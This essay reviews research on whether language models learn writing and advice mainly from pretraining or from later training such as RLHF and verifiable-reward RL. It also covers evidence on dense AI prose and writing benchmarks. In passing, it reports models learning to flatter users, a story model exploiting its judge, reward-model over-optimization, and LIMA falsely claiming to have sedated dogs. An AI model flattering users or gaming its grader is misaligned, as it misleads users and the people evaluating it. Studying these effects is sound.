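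This doesn't establish that GPT-4o's advice was bad. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being within three weeks, no matter who gives the advice. A good suggestion about a career might make someone more anxious at first and help a year later. The study also had no group that received advice from a person or had no conversation, so we can't tell whether a friend or a counselor would have done better. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the participant did produce slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than withholding it, so the measure could detect small differences. But even with this information, the advice group did no better than the control group.

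Other trials have found larger effects in the short term than in the long term, or effects that are hard to attribute to the advice. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's mood more than writing in a journal, but it measured their mood only at that moment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small gains in well-being over six weeks, with no significant change in depression, anxiety or stress. The app it tested included activities based on psychological research, so the language model's own advice may have contributed little to the gains. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely, but they stopped using the assistants for everything, not only for advice.

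People can even like advice that is bad for them. A person who has quarreled with a friend may like being told that the friend was wrong. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such flattering advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in a conflict. Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the model flattered them more, but this result was exploratory and doesn't prove that flattery was the cause. A model trained on users' immediate reactions would learn to flatter them, unless the raters recognized the flattery and marked it down.

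Giving plausible advice may therefore be a much easier skill than giving good advice, and it fits Wei's conditions much better. Readers can judge in a minute whether advice is plausible, many of them can do so at once, and they can rank one answer above another. Developers have used such judgments to train the models that do well in these studies. Advice that improves people's lives fails every one of Wei's conditions, but nobody has yet shown that a model gives it more reliably than a person does, so advice is a weaker counterexample to the verifiability thesis than it first appeared. Prose and style are better counterexamples for now, because GPT-3 wrote passable news without a grader, and GPT-4o became better at imitating novelists when it trained on more of their work.

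## Experiments that separate pretraining from later training

The chat models that did well with readers had gone through every stage of training, so we can't tell from their success at which stage they learned to write or give advice. We can learn more by taking one pretrained model, varying the later training, and comparing the results. Some researchers have kept the later training to a minimum to see how much a base model can already do. Others have added training against a grader to see how much that improves on imitation.

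### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Together the examples were about as long as *War and Peace*. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

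Crowd workers then compared the new model, also called LIMA, with commercial models on 300 other requests.

| LIMA compared with | Workers preferred LIMA or saw no difference |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favor. Workers preferred GPT-4's response outright 57% of the time, so LIMA did not match the best model of the day. But it did better than both DaVinci003 and a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

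Zhou and colleagues explain this with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which format to use with people. Their best evidence comes from testing LIMA in longer conversations. Its 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed on one of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach this skill from nothing, so the model had probably learned most of it from the dialogue in its pretraining text.

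Human judgment still influenced LIMA through the choice of training examples and the choice of the final model. The Stack Exchange answers needed a score of at least 10 from the site's users, and the researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand. In a test with a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the helpfulness of its responses by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference. The researchers chose the final version of LIMA by hand, using a separate set of 50 requests. They couldn't rely on the next-token loss, because as training went on, the loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse while the model's responses got better.

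When asked how to help a bright six-year-old who found other children boring, LIMA gave plausible advice, suggesting play dates and clubs much as a parenting website might. But when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." It was claiming an experience that a person on a forum could have had but a language model could not. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed how to turn down a bad request, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive ones. Zhou and colleagues also warn that it was less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer.

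### Prompting a base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked whether a base model needs any further training. They began by comparing Llama 2 with its chat version, which had been through RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 requests. At every position in its answers, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the remaining tokens were words like "However", "Thank" and "Remember", which set the tone, organize the answer or introduce a warning.

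This agreement is limited evidence that the two models would write similar answers, because the base model always received the chat model's text up to that point. When it chose a different token, that choice never affected the text that followed. If the base model had written its own answer, with a 22.3% chance of disagreement at each token, it would have diverged from the chat model's answer within about five tokens on average. A single early word can also determine whether the rest of the response helps or refuses.

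Their second experiment is more informative because the base models wrote their own answers. The researchers prompted them with a general instruction and three sample exchanges, a method called URIAL. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

| Model | Base model, request only | Base model, three examples | Developer's fine-tuned version |
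|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised fine-tuning) |

Three examples in the prompt almost closed the gap for the smaller Llama model and more than closed it for the other two. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the base models must already have been able to write such responses. A base model's low score on a request without examples may only mean that the prompt didn't make clear what kind of text should come next.

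However, RLHF had partly shaped the examples themselves. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people often disliked plain answers, even correct ones, and preferred the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they rewrote their examples with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. They suspect that ChatGPT makes so many lists because its reward model favored them. The style mattered a great deal, since the smaller Llama model scored only 3.18 with ordinary examples and no general instruction. The prompt therefore passed on some of what OpenAI had learned from human preferences, and OpenAI's models then judged the results. But human annotators agreed with those judgments in 87.8% of comparisons, so the improvement wasn't only a quirk of the judges.

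The open models, with or without URIAL, lagged behind OpenAI's mainly on code, math and science, and roughly matched them on other requests. Lin and colleagues say that code and math may still require fine-tuning. The verifiability thesis predicts the opposite pattern, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, may be better at spotting wrong calculations than bad advice.

### Training summarizers on human preferences

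The main early evidence that a grader can take a hard-to-verify skill beyond its demonstrations comes from summarization. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had added a "TL;DR" summary of their own. They fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate these summaries and then used RLHF, with about 65,000 human choices between two summaries of the same post. During reinforcement learning, the model maximized

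R = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model now gives to the summary, and p_old is the probability that the imitation model gave it. If a summary has become 100 times as likely, the penalty is 4.6β. A larger β keeps the model closer to human text.

People then compared the models' summaries with the Reddit authors' own. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on feedback, and 43% of the time when it came from a model ten times larger trained only to imitate. For a feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65%, even after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. When people rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45% of this model's summaries, compared with 23% of the Reddit authors' and 20% of those from an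 imitation model of the same size.

The imitation models always picked their most likely token, which in theory should filter out scattered errors, but even the largest did not surpass the people they imitated. Stiennon and colleagues note that the method worked for news, where an imitation model surpassed the reference summaries, though it copied extensively from the articles.

On news summaries, which it had never seen in training, the reward model matched people's choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66.9%). A reward model this noisy can still be useful because training averages over a very large number of scores. Scattered errors largely cancel out, while the effect of a consistent preference, such as for covering the main points of the post, accumulates.

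A grader's consistent errors also add up. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, varying the penalty weight β, and had people judge each model's summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries at first improved. Then people began to like them less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually its scores became "anti-correlated with human preferences". Optimizing for ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and the best it produced were much worse than the best from optimizing for the reward models. An imperfect grader can thus improve a skill for a while, and a better one can improve it for longer.

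When people compared two summaries by the feedback models, the imitation model gave their preferred summary the higher probability no more than half the time, which is no better than chance. The reward model scored their preferred summary higher 62% of the time. This fits the theoretical argument that predicting human text well is different from judging which text is best.

How far this counts against imitation depends on how good the demonstrations were. People had written the TL;DRs quickly for strangers on Reddit, so surpassing them doesn't show that the models could surpass professional writers. Length explained about a third of the difference between the two larger models. The human comparisons also took thousands of hours, which could have been spent on collecting better demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test this alternative.

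*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) suggests that better demonstrations could close much of the gap. People commented on 100 model-written summaries, the model revised them in response, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the best revisions. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time (±5 points). The rate was 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries, 35% for InstructGPT and 19% for GPT-3. The training step was pure imitation, but the improvement came from people's criticism of the model's own attempts. People can therefore pass on their judgments of quality through the choice of examples as well as through a reward.

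### Reinforcement learning for chat and creative writing

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering math problems. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, applied the same idea to everyday requests, such as writing an essay outline or a meal plan. Their models wrote a plan and then an answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the answer. The researchers tried this on small Llama and Qwen models, with and without first training them to imitate about 6,000 plans and answers by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

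| Model | Training after pretraining | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | −28.7 | 31.8 |
| | Imitation | 11.5 | 75.1 |
| | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 80.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning only | 15.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | None | −20.8 | 36.7 |
| | Imitation | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 65.7 |
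| | Reinforcement learning only | 29.0 | 54.0 |

The chat score averages three tests, one of which runs from −100 to 100. The writing score runs from 0 to 100.

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in creative writing. It raised Llama's score by 43 points, and reinforcement learning added six more. Qwen gained 33 points from imitation, then lost four in reinforcement learning. In chat, reinforcement learning made a larger difference, adding 24 points for Llama and 16 for Qwen. But the gains from imitation can't be credited to human text alone, because Gemini had already been through reinforcement learning. The base models' scores probably also understate their ability, because the models received only a short instruction, and the URIAL results suggest that a few examples would have helped them a lot.

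Language models, not human readers, judged the chat and writing tests. A reward model and a model judge may share preferences that readers don't, such as a preference for tidy structure. The study's best model, which has eight billion parameters, scored 84.3 for creative writing, while GPT-4o scored 77.8. People might have ranked the two differently, since model judges have agreed poorly with people about stories. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can raise scores on tasks without an answer key, but weaker evidence that it produced better writing.

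Bhaskar and colleagues also tested models that had been trained to reason only on math problems. They scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the models trained on everyday requests. Practice on checkable tasks evidently did little to improve performance on hard-to-check ones, at least for models of this size.

### Giving base models many attempts

The equivalent question for checkable tasks is whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Testing a model once per problem can't distinguish these two possibilities, because a model that solves a problem only occasionally will usually fail on a single attempt.

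Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they sampled n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and counted the correct ones, c. The chance that k answers picked at random from these include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

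where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then averaged this over all the problems. The table shows how one model with seven billion parameters did on competition math problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RLVR | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
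| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RLVR nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about five percentage points. Given many attempts at the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results for code were similar. On one set of programming problems, a model solved 20 after RLVR, and it had solved 19 of those before RLVR.

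A model can guess the right answer to a math problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. Guessing can't explain the results for code, since a random program would almost never pass all the tests.

The researchers also tested a model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Unlike the RLVR model, it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, only imitation, not reinforcement learning, extended what the model could do. But DeepSeek-R1's solutions were worth imitating partly because it had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that this stage is unnecessary.

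*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) came to a similar conclusion with a smaller model. It examined 29 school math problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly improved how the model laid out its answers, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

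*ProRL* (2025) concludes, in contrast, that reinforcement learning can discover new ways to solve problems if it goes on long enough. Training ran for much longer than usual, with periodic resets and a penalty for straying from a reference model. The resulting model solved some problems that its starting model never solved, and it improved most where the starting model had been weak.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is unconvinced because the graphs in *ProRL* stop at 256 attempts, which is too few to show that a base model would never succeed. He also points out that improvements at each step multiply in long problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 1 in 10²⁰, so it would fail in any practical test. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time. It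 would seem to have gained a new ability, even though it could already do every step. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the practical difference is enormous.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reviewed both sides and found that how researchers measure success can reverse the conclusion. Some studies had given the RLVR model more attempts than the base model, or had tested on problems that may have been in the training data. Several well-known gains shrank or disappeared when Tu and colleagues matched the number of attempts, the prompts and the versions of the test. But studies that require valid reasoning as well as a correct answer often find larger gains from RLVR. Tu and colleagues conclude that claims of better reasoning should remain provisional without such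 controls, not that RLVR is ineffective.

The experiments by Yue and colleagues and in *ProRL* used open models that were small compared with the leading commercial ones, and far less reinforcement learning than companies use in 2026. Models have since produced new mathematical results, so we can't infer the limits of RLVR today from these experiments. They are better evidence that pretraining can leave a model with many abilities it seldom displays.

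This experiment is hard to repeat on prose. A program can pick the one correct solution out of 256, but an excellent essay among 256 drafts is of little use until somebody finds it. A base model's occasional good writing therefore matters less to users than its reliability, which a grader can improve.

### Counting the bits

In July 2026, Byrnes argued more generally that language models still get most of their capability from imitation. He acknowledges that RLVR is important, but compares it to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest. We can use his example to work through part of his case, an argument about information.

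Suppose a model succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time after pretraining and 90% of the time after reinforcement learning. Its success rate has gone up by a factor of 900. Each doubling counts as one bit, so the increase is log₂(900), or about 10 bits.

If the answer is 20 tokens long, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, a network that picked tokens at random would have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing it. Raising that chance to 0.1% takes about 322 bits. By this measure, imitation supplied 97% of the improvement. Byrnes's figures are invented, but imitation would account for most of the improvement under most similar assumptions, because almost every sequence of random tokens is nonsense.

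The two methods also differ in how much information they get from each example. An attempt that a program marks only as pass or fail carries on average

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance of success. At a success rate of 0.1%, a pass carries about 10 bits because it is so surprising, but it happens only once in a thousand attempts. A failure carries about 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits per attempt, and an attempt may be thousands of tokens long. The average rises to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and peaks at 1 bit at 50%.

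In pretraining, by contrast, every token carries information. The made-up probabilities for "The soup was too salty." gave a total penalty of 16.9, or 24 bits, for six tokens. Some of this is noise, since the model gains little from learning that this writer chose "soup" over "stew". Even so, pretraining provides far more information for the same computation. Byrnes estimates that RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of all training computation.

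This is also why imitation has to come first. A model that starts with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success will practically never succeed, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

Besides the arithmetic, Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues, though he cautions that their models are out of date. He also cites an analysis of a model's internal workings, which found that reinforcement learning mainly taught the model when to use strategies it already had. His other evidence is that AI companies still buy human demonstrations and that models still write most of their reasoning in readable language. Imitating people would produce readable reasoning, whereas rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep it readable.

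### Objections to the count

Several readers replied that some bits matter more than others. A model uses some of its information to store facts such as which pastry a bakery is known for. General habits of reasoning might take up much less information and matter far more. One reader observed that a complete reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code. By this argument, a stage that supplies 0.01% of the information could supply much more than 0.01% of what makes a model useful.

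The count also depends on the starting point. Most of the 322 bits in the example go toward producing sensible text at all. If we start instead from a model that writes fluently but has only a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem, raising that chance to 0.1% takes 10 bits, the same as the later reinforcement learning. Fluent English is only a precondition for mathematics, but it is a large part of writing good prose, so it makes more sense to count the bits for fluency when the skill is prose. Imitation then deserves most of the credit.

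Another objection starts from how much companies spend on reinforcement learning, which one rough estimate puts at 20% of the computation they use for training. If they spend sensibly, an extra dollar should bring the same benefit in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning contributes almost nothing. Byrnes replies that it makes a small change to the model that is very valuable to companies. They would get the same change by imitation if they could, since that is cheaper, and they do so whenever a stronger model is available. But imitation can't advance the strongest model, because there is no better model to copy.

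Diminishing returns also help to explain the spending. According to one reply, the part of the next-token loss that training can still remove shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of it. A company that has already spent heavily on pretraining may gain more by spending its next dollar on reinforcement learning, even if pretraining supplied most of what the model knows. Reinforcement learning can also save human effort, because writing a program to check a math answer takes a person much less time than writing out the solution.

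Both replies are reasonable, and they show that Byrnes and his critics are partly answering different questions. Byrnes asks where a model's abilities came from, while a company deciding what to buy wants to know what would improve the model next. The verifiability thesis is about how easy it is to train AI to do a task, which involves both questions.

Readable reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, as some readers also pointed out. A mathematician with a new insight still writes it in familiar words, and a model might likewise reason in new ways while its text remains ordinary. Other readers noted that current models program much better than one would expect from imitating existing code. Byrnes answers that mathematicians can generally follow the new mathematical results using concepts people had already developed.

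One reader suggested giving a leading 2026 base model a thousand attempts at current programming and math problems. This would show how much of today's performance on checkable tasks was already present after pretraining.

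## Current models: is prose getting worse as checkable skills improve?

If language models learned to write mostly by imitating people, later training that rewards other things could leave their prose no better, or make it worse. Some people who build and use these models think this has happened.

Nathan Lambert, who helps to train the Olmo models, makes the complaint in *Why AI writing is mid*, an opinion piece in his newsletter Interconnects. He finds that models sometimes produce a great sentence but rarely several in a row. He gives five reasons why training after pretraining suppresses good prose:

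- Preference training balances many goals, such as helpfulness and honesty. Style is harder to measure than most of them, so developers are less likely to optimize it.
- Companies train models to suit the average user. Users disagree about what good writing is, so this tends to remove anything unusual.
- Good writing often takes longer to read. Most users want information quickly, and the people who create training data often earn a fixed amount per item, which gives them a reason to pass over richer answers.
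- Training also picks up preferences that are easier to detect, such as a liking for flattery or for long answers.
- Companies train models to be neutral, but the best writing expresses a clear opinion.

Lambert thinks base models show that great writing is possible, though they produce it unreliably. He also thinks there is little money in great writing. He says GPT-4.5, which was only lightly fine-tuned, wrote slightly better prose, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and unprofitable.

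Y Combinator, which invests in startups, went further in autumn 2026. In its *Requests for Startups*, Jared Friedman writes that models have "actually gotten worse at writing" while improving at code and math, and that they sound more robotic than the models of 2024 and 2025. He blames the rewards that make models good at code. This is also an opinion, as Friedman offers no measurements, and Y Combinator has a reason to describe the problem as large because it wants startups to solve it.

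Lambert finds the prose bland, but people who work with coding agents complain that it is too dense, and the two faults may have different causes. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of agents such as Claude Code, which often use terms like "load-bearing" and "gated on". Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the university, built a translator for it that has had over a million views on X.

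### Measuring features that make text hard to read

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured the second fault. They collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, at different stages of training.

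| Setting | What each model wrote | Models | Human text for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ten conversations, on topics such as renting or getting a dog | 12 | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | Replies in five sessions of finding and fixing bugs | 9 | Stack Exchange |
| Essays | Ten essays on each of seven school assignments | 14 | 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students |

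In the chat and coding settings, another language model played the user. The researchers removed code blocks and analyzed only the prose. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading.

One of these is the object relative clause without "that", as in Kimi K2.5's phrase "the job you hate". "The job" is the object of "hate", so readers have to keep it in mind until they reach the verb. Adding "that", as in "the job that you hate", would signal that a clause is starting. The shorter version is still clear here, as it is in many of the study's examples. A text with a high count therefore has more places where readers might have trouble, but they won't necessarily have trouble at each one.

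Another feature is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" and GPT-5.6 Terra's "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item." Readers use the difference between living and nonliving things to work out who is doing what, so a mismatch can make them reinterpret the sentence. The mismatch also saves words, because a model that writes "this asymmetry bites" doesn't have to explain what problem the asymmetry causes.

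The researchers also counted stacks of three or more nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), long distances between grammatically linked words, and rare word combinations.

All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more inanimate subjects and rarer word combinations than the student essays did. In chat, most also put linked words farther apart and used more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that" than the subtitles did. Both comparisons are imperfect, because subtitles record short spoken lines and a good adult essayist might also use rarer word combinations than a school student.

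The researchers therefore added a second control, in which a program translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This kept roughly the same meaning but replaced the wording. If a feature became less common after translation, the model could have expressed the same content without it. Rare word combinations became less common in nearly all the frontier models' texts in all three settings. The same was largely true of inanimate subjects, nouns used as verbs, and clauses without "that". Clauses with "that" became more common, so the models had been leaving out an optional word.

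Translation tends to make any writing more ordinary, so some of this change was to be expected. But text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little or not at all on the measures of rare word combinations. The effect was larger in the Olmo model trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and larger still in the one trained to reason, which resembled the frontier models. The comparison with the base model uses only essays, because that model couldn't hold a conversation. This pattern suggests that the features come from later training rather than from human text, which fits the earlier evidence that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability to write.

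The effects were smaller in essays than in chat or coding. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges put more pressure on a model to compress what it writes.

Prose doesn't always seem to get worse as checkable skills improve. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these measures, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had acknowledged that communication was a concern for users of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was also much better at checkable work. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a tester who used it to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 also improved in both respects, according to *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026). It scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench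 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5, and Anthropic says it writes more clearly.

An important limit of the study is that it measured features that usually make reading harder but did not test whether people understood the text. Readers who know a subject may not mind a dense reply about it. The sample was also small, with one conversation per model on each topic, all in English.

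### Training a model to use fewer words

Clark and colleagues suspect that models trained on human text came to write this way because of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This training rewards correct answers but not clear writing, and limits on how much text a model can handle may favor packing more into fewer words.

They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence, for which it received the reward

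R = c × f − λ × n

Here c is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it has the right format and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. The answer-checking program accepted both "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", but the first is one token shorter. With λ = 0.03, a correct sentence of 12 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 13 tokens earns 0.61.

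The researchers ran the training 24 times with different settings. Half the runs also used the common penalty for straying from the starting model, with a weight of β = 0.04. In theory, a model that responds optimally to both penalties multiplies its odds of choosing the shorter version by e^(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved. If the shorter version saves one token and the model originally used it half the time, it would now use it 68% of the time at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1.

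In the experiment, the share of short versions rose gradually when the model had to stay close to its starting point. Without that restriction, even the smallest length penalty made it leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in the two constructions where it had been trained to do so. People vary more, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

In the runs with neither penalty, the model ended up using the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Rewarding correct answers could therefore push it far from a human mixture of the two versions, but in no consistent direction. The length penalty made the model shift consistently toward the short version.

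The model also became more likely to leave out "that" in expressions it hadn't practiced, such as "so that we could follow along" and "sure that the door was locked". Of four less similar choices the researchers tested, only one shifted. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only in the runs without the restriction. The penalty didn't change its use of the passive or of "in order to", and it had almost always written "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies" from the start.

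So a length penalty can change a model's grammar, and the change can carry over to similar constructions. This doesn't establish that the same thing happened to Claude or GPT. The researchers chose the penalty themselves, tested it on a model that was tiny by current standards, and couldn't retrain a frontier model with and without such a penalty. They infer the cause in Claude and GPT from the resemblance between those models' writing and the small model's.

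### What professional writers prefer

In blind comparisons, professional writers have mostly preferred newer models. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranks 35 models on creative, business and everyday writing, with requests ranging from bedtime stories to emails to a landlord. Surge AI recruited screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers as judges, and reports more than 5,000 blind comparisons.

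| Models, from older to newer | Ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | 955, 980, 1038, 1061 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 | 1015, 1046, 1038, 1038, 1055 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash | 1053, 1066, 1075 |
| Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6, K3 | 885, 993, 1026, 1066 |

If these ratings work like chess ratings, the judges would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2 about 65% of the time. Several of the smaller changes between versions are within the margin of error, but no family shows a clear decline. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating, 1118, although it was among the models whose prose Clark and colleagues found difficult.

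Both results could be right, because a model might write a good story and still explain a bug badly. The writers judged texts that had been requested as pieces of writing, while the dense style was most noticeable in long conversations and coding sessions.

The ranking has its own weaknesses as evidence of a trend. Surge AI has an interest in the subject because it sells training data to AI developers. The list also contains no models from 2024, so it can't test Friedman's full claim, though the successors to its several 2025 models usually did better. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred GPT-4o, from 2024, to GPT-5 on almost every measure, which supports the complaint, at least for advice.

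Rankings by automatic judges can't settle whether models' prose is getting worse. Surge AI found that the grader for one popular creative writing test agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. In one case, it strongly favored a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, which a professional judge called "excessive to the point of parody". *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reported a test in which language models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners.

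Scores published at different times are also hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains that ratings on one such test depend on the pool of models, so adding or removing a model can change the ratings even if the stories stay the same. The ratings in the table avoid this problem because they all come from the same list.

### Neglect, side effects or narrowing

Where prose has stalled or declined, the reason may be that companies were working on other things. In January 2026, a user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and promised that later versions would write better. The writers'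 ratings rose with each later GPT version in the table, though from a low starting point.

If neglect is the problem, training a model directly on writing should help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote several stories for each request, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion of good writing. Each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps the researchers added a criterion, which counted for half the reward, while the earlier ones shared the other half equally.

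In 70.5% of comparisons, people preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's. With a fixed list of criteria, the reward kept rising but the stories soon stopped improving, because the model had learned to exploit the judge. Changing the criteria delayed this exploitation, and the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. The result shows that developers can improve prose with an imperfect grader, though beating a small model's first attempts doesn't make a model a good writer.

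Neglect is a better explanation for a lack of progress than for a new fault, such as the growing density of the Olmo models' text. The growing density looks more like a side effect of training for correct answers, as suggested by Friedman and by Clark and colleagues. But the side effect must be avoidable, since Opus 5.5 became better at code while its prose became less dense. Either Anthropic found a way to reward clarity as well, or it changed something else that had been causing the problem.

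Lambert's reasons mostly concern narrowing, in which training on the combined preferences of many people pulls a model toward a single safe style. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested at which stage of training this happens. They had models from each stage of two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories. They then measured how predictable the writing was by testing how well a base model from the other family predicted each token.

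| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2: change in surprise from base | Zephyr: change in surprise from base |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| Preference training | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | −7.7% | Not used |

Almost all of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training seems to have strengthened a style particular to each family without making the writing more predictable to an outside model. Each family's fully trained model predicted the stories written after preference training better than those from the stage before. The checkable rewards had almost no effect on either measure.

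This suggests that Lambert is right about narrowing, but that preference training may not cause most of it. The two stages are hard to separate completely because developers often fine-tune on text by other chat models, which may pass on a style that came from those models' own preference training.

Narrowing also seems to affect a model's usual style more than its underlying ability. Experts preferred human imitations of an author to AI ones, but fine-tuning GPT-4o on the author's books was enough to reverse that preference.

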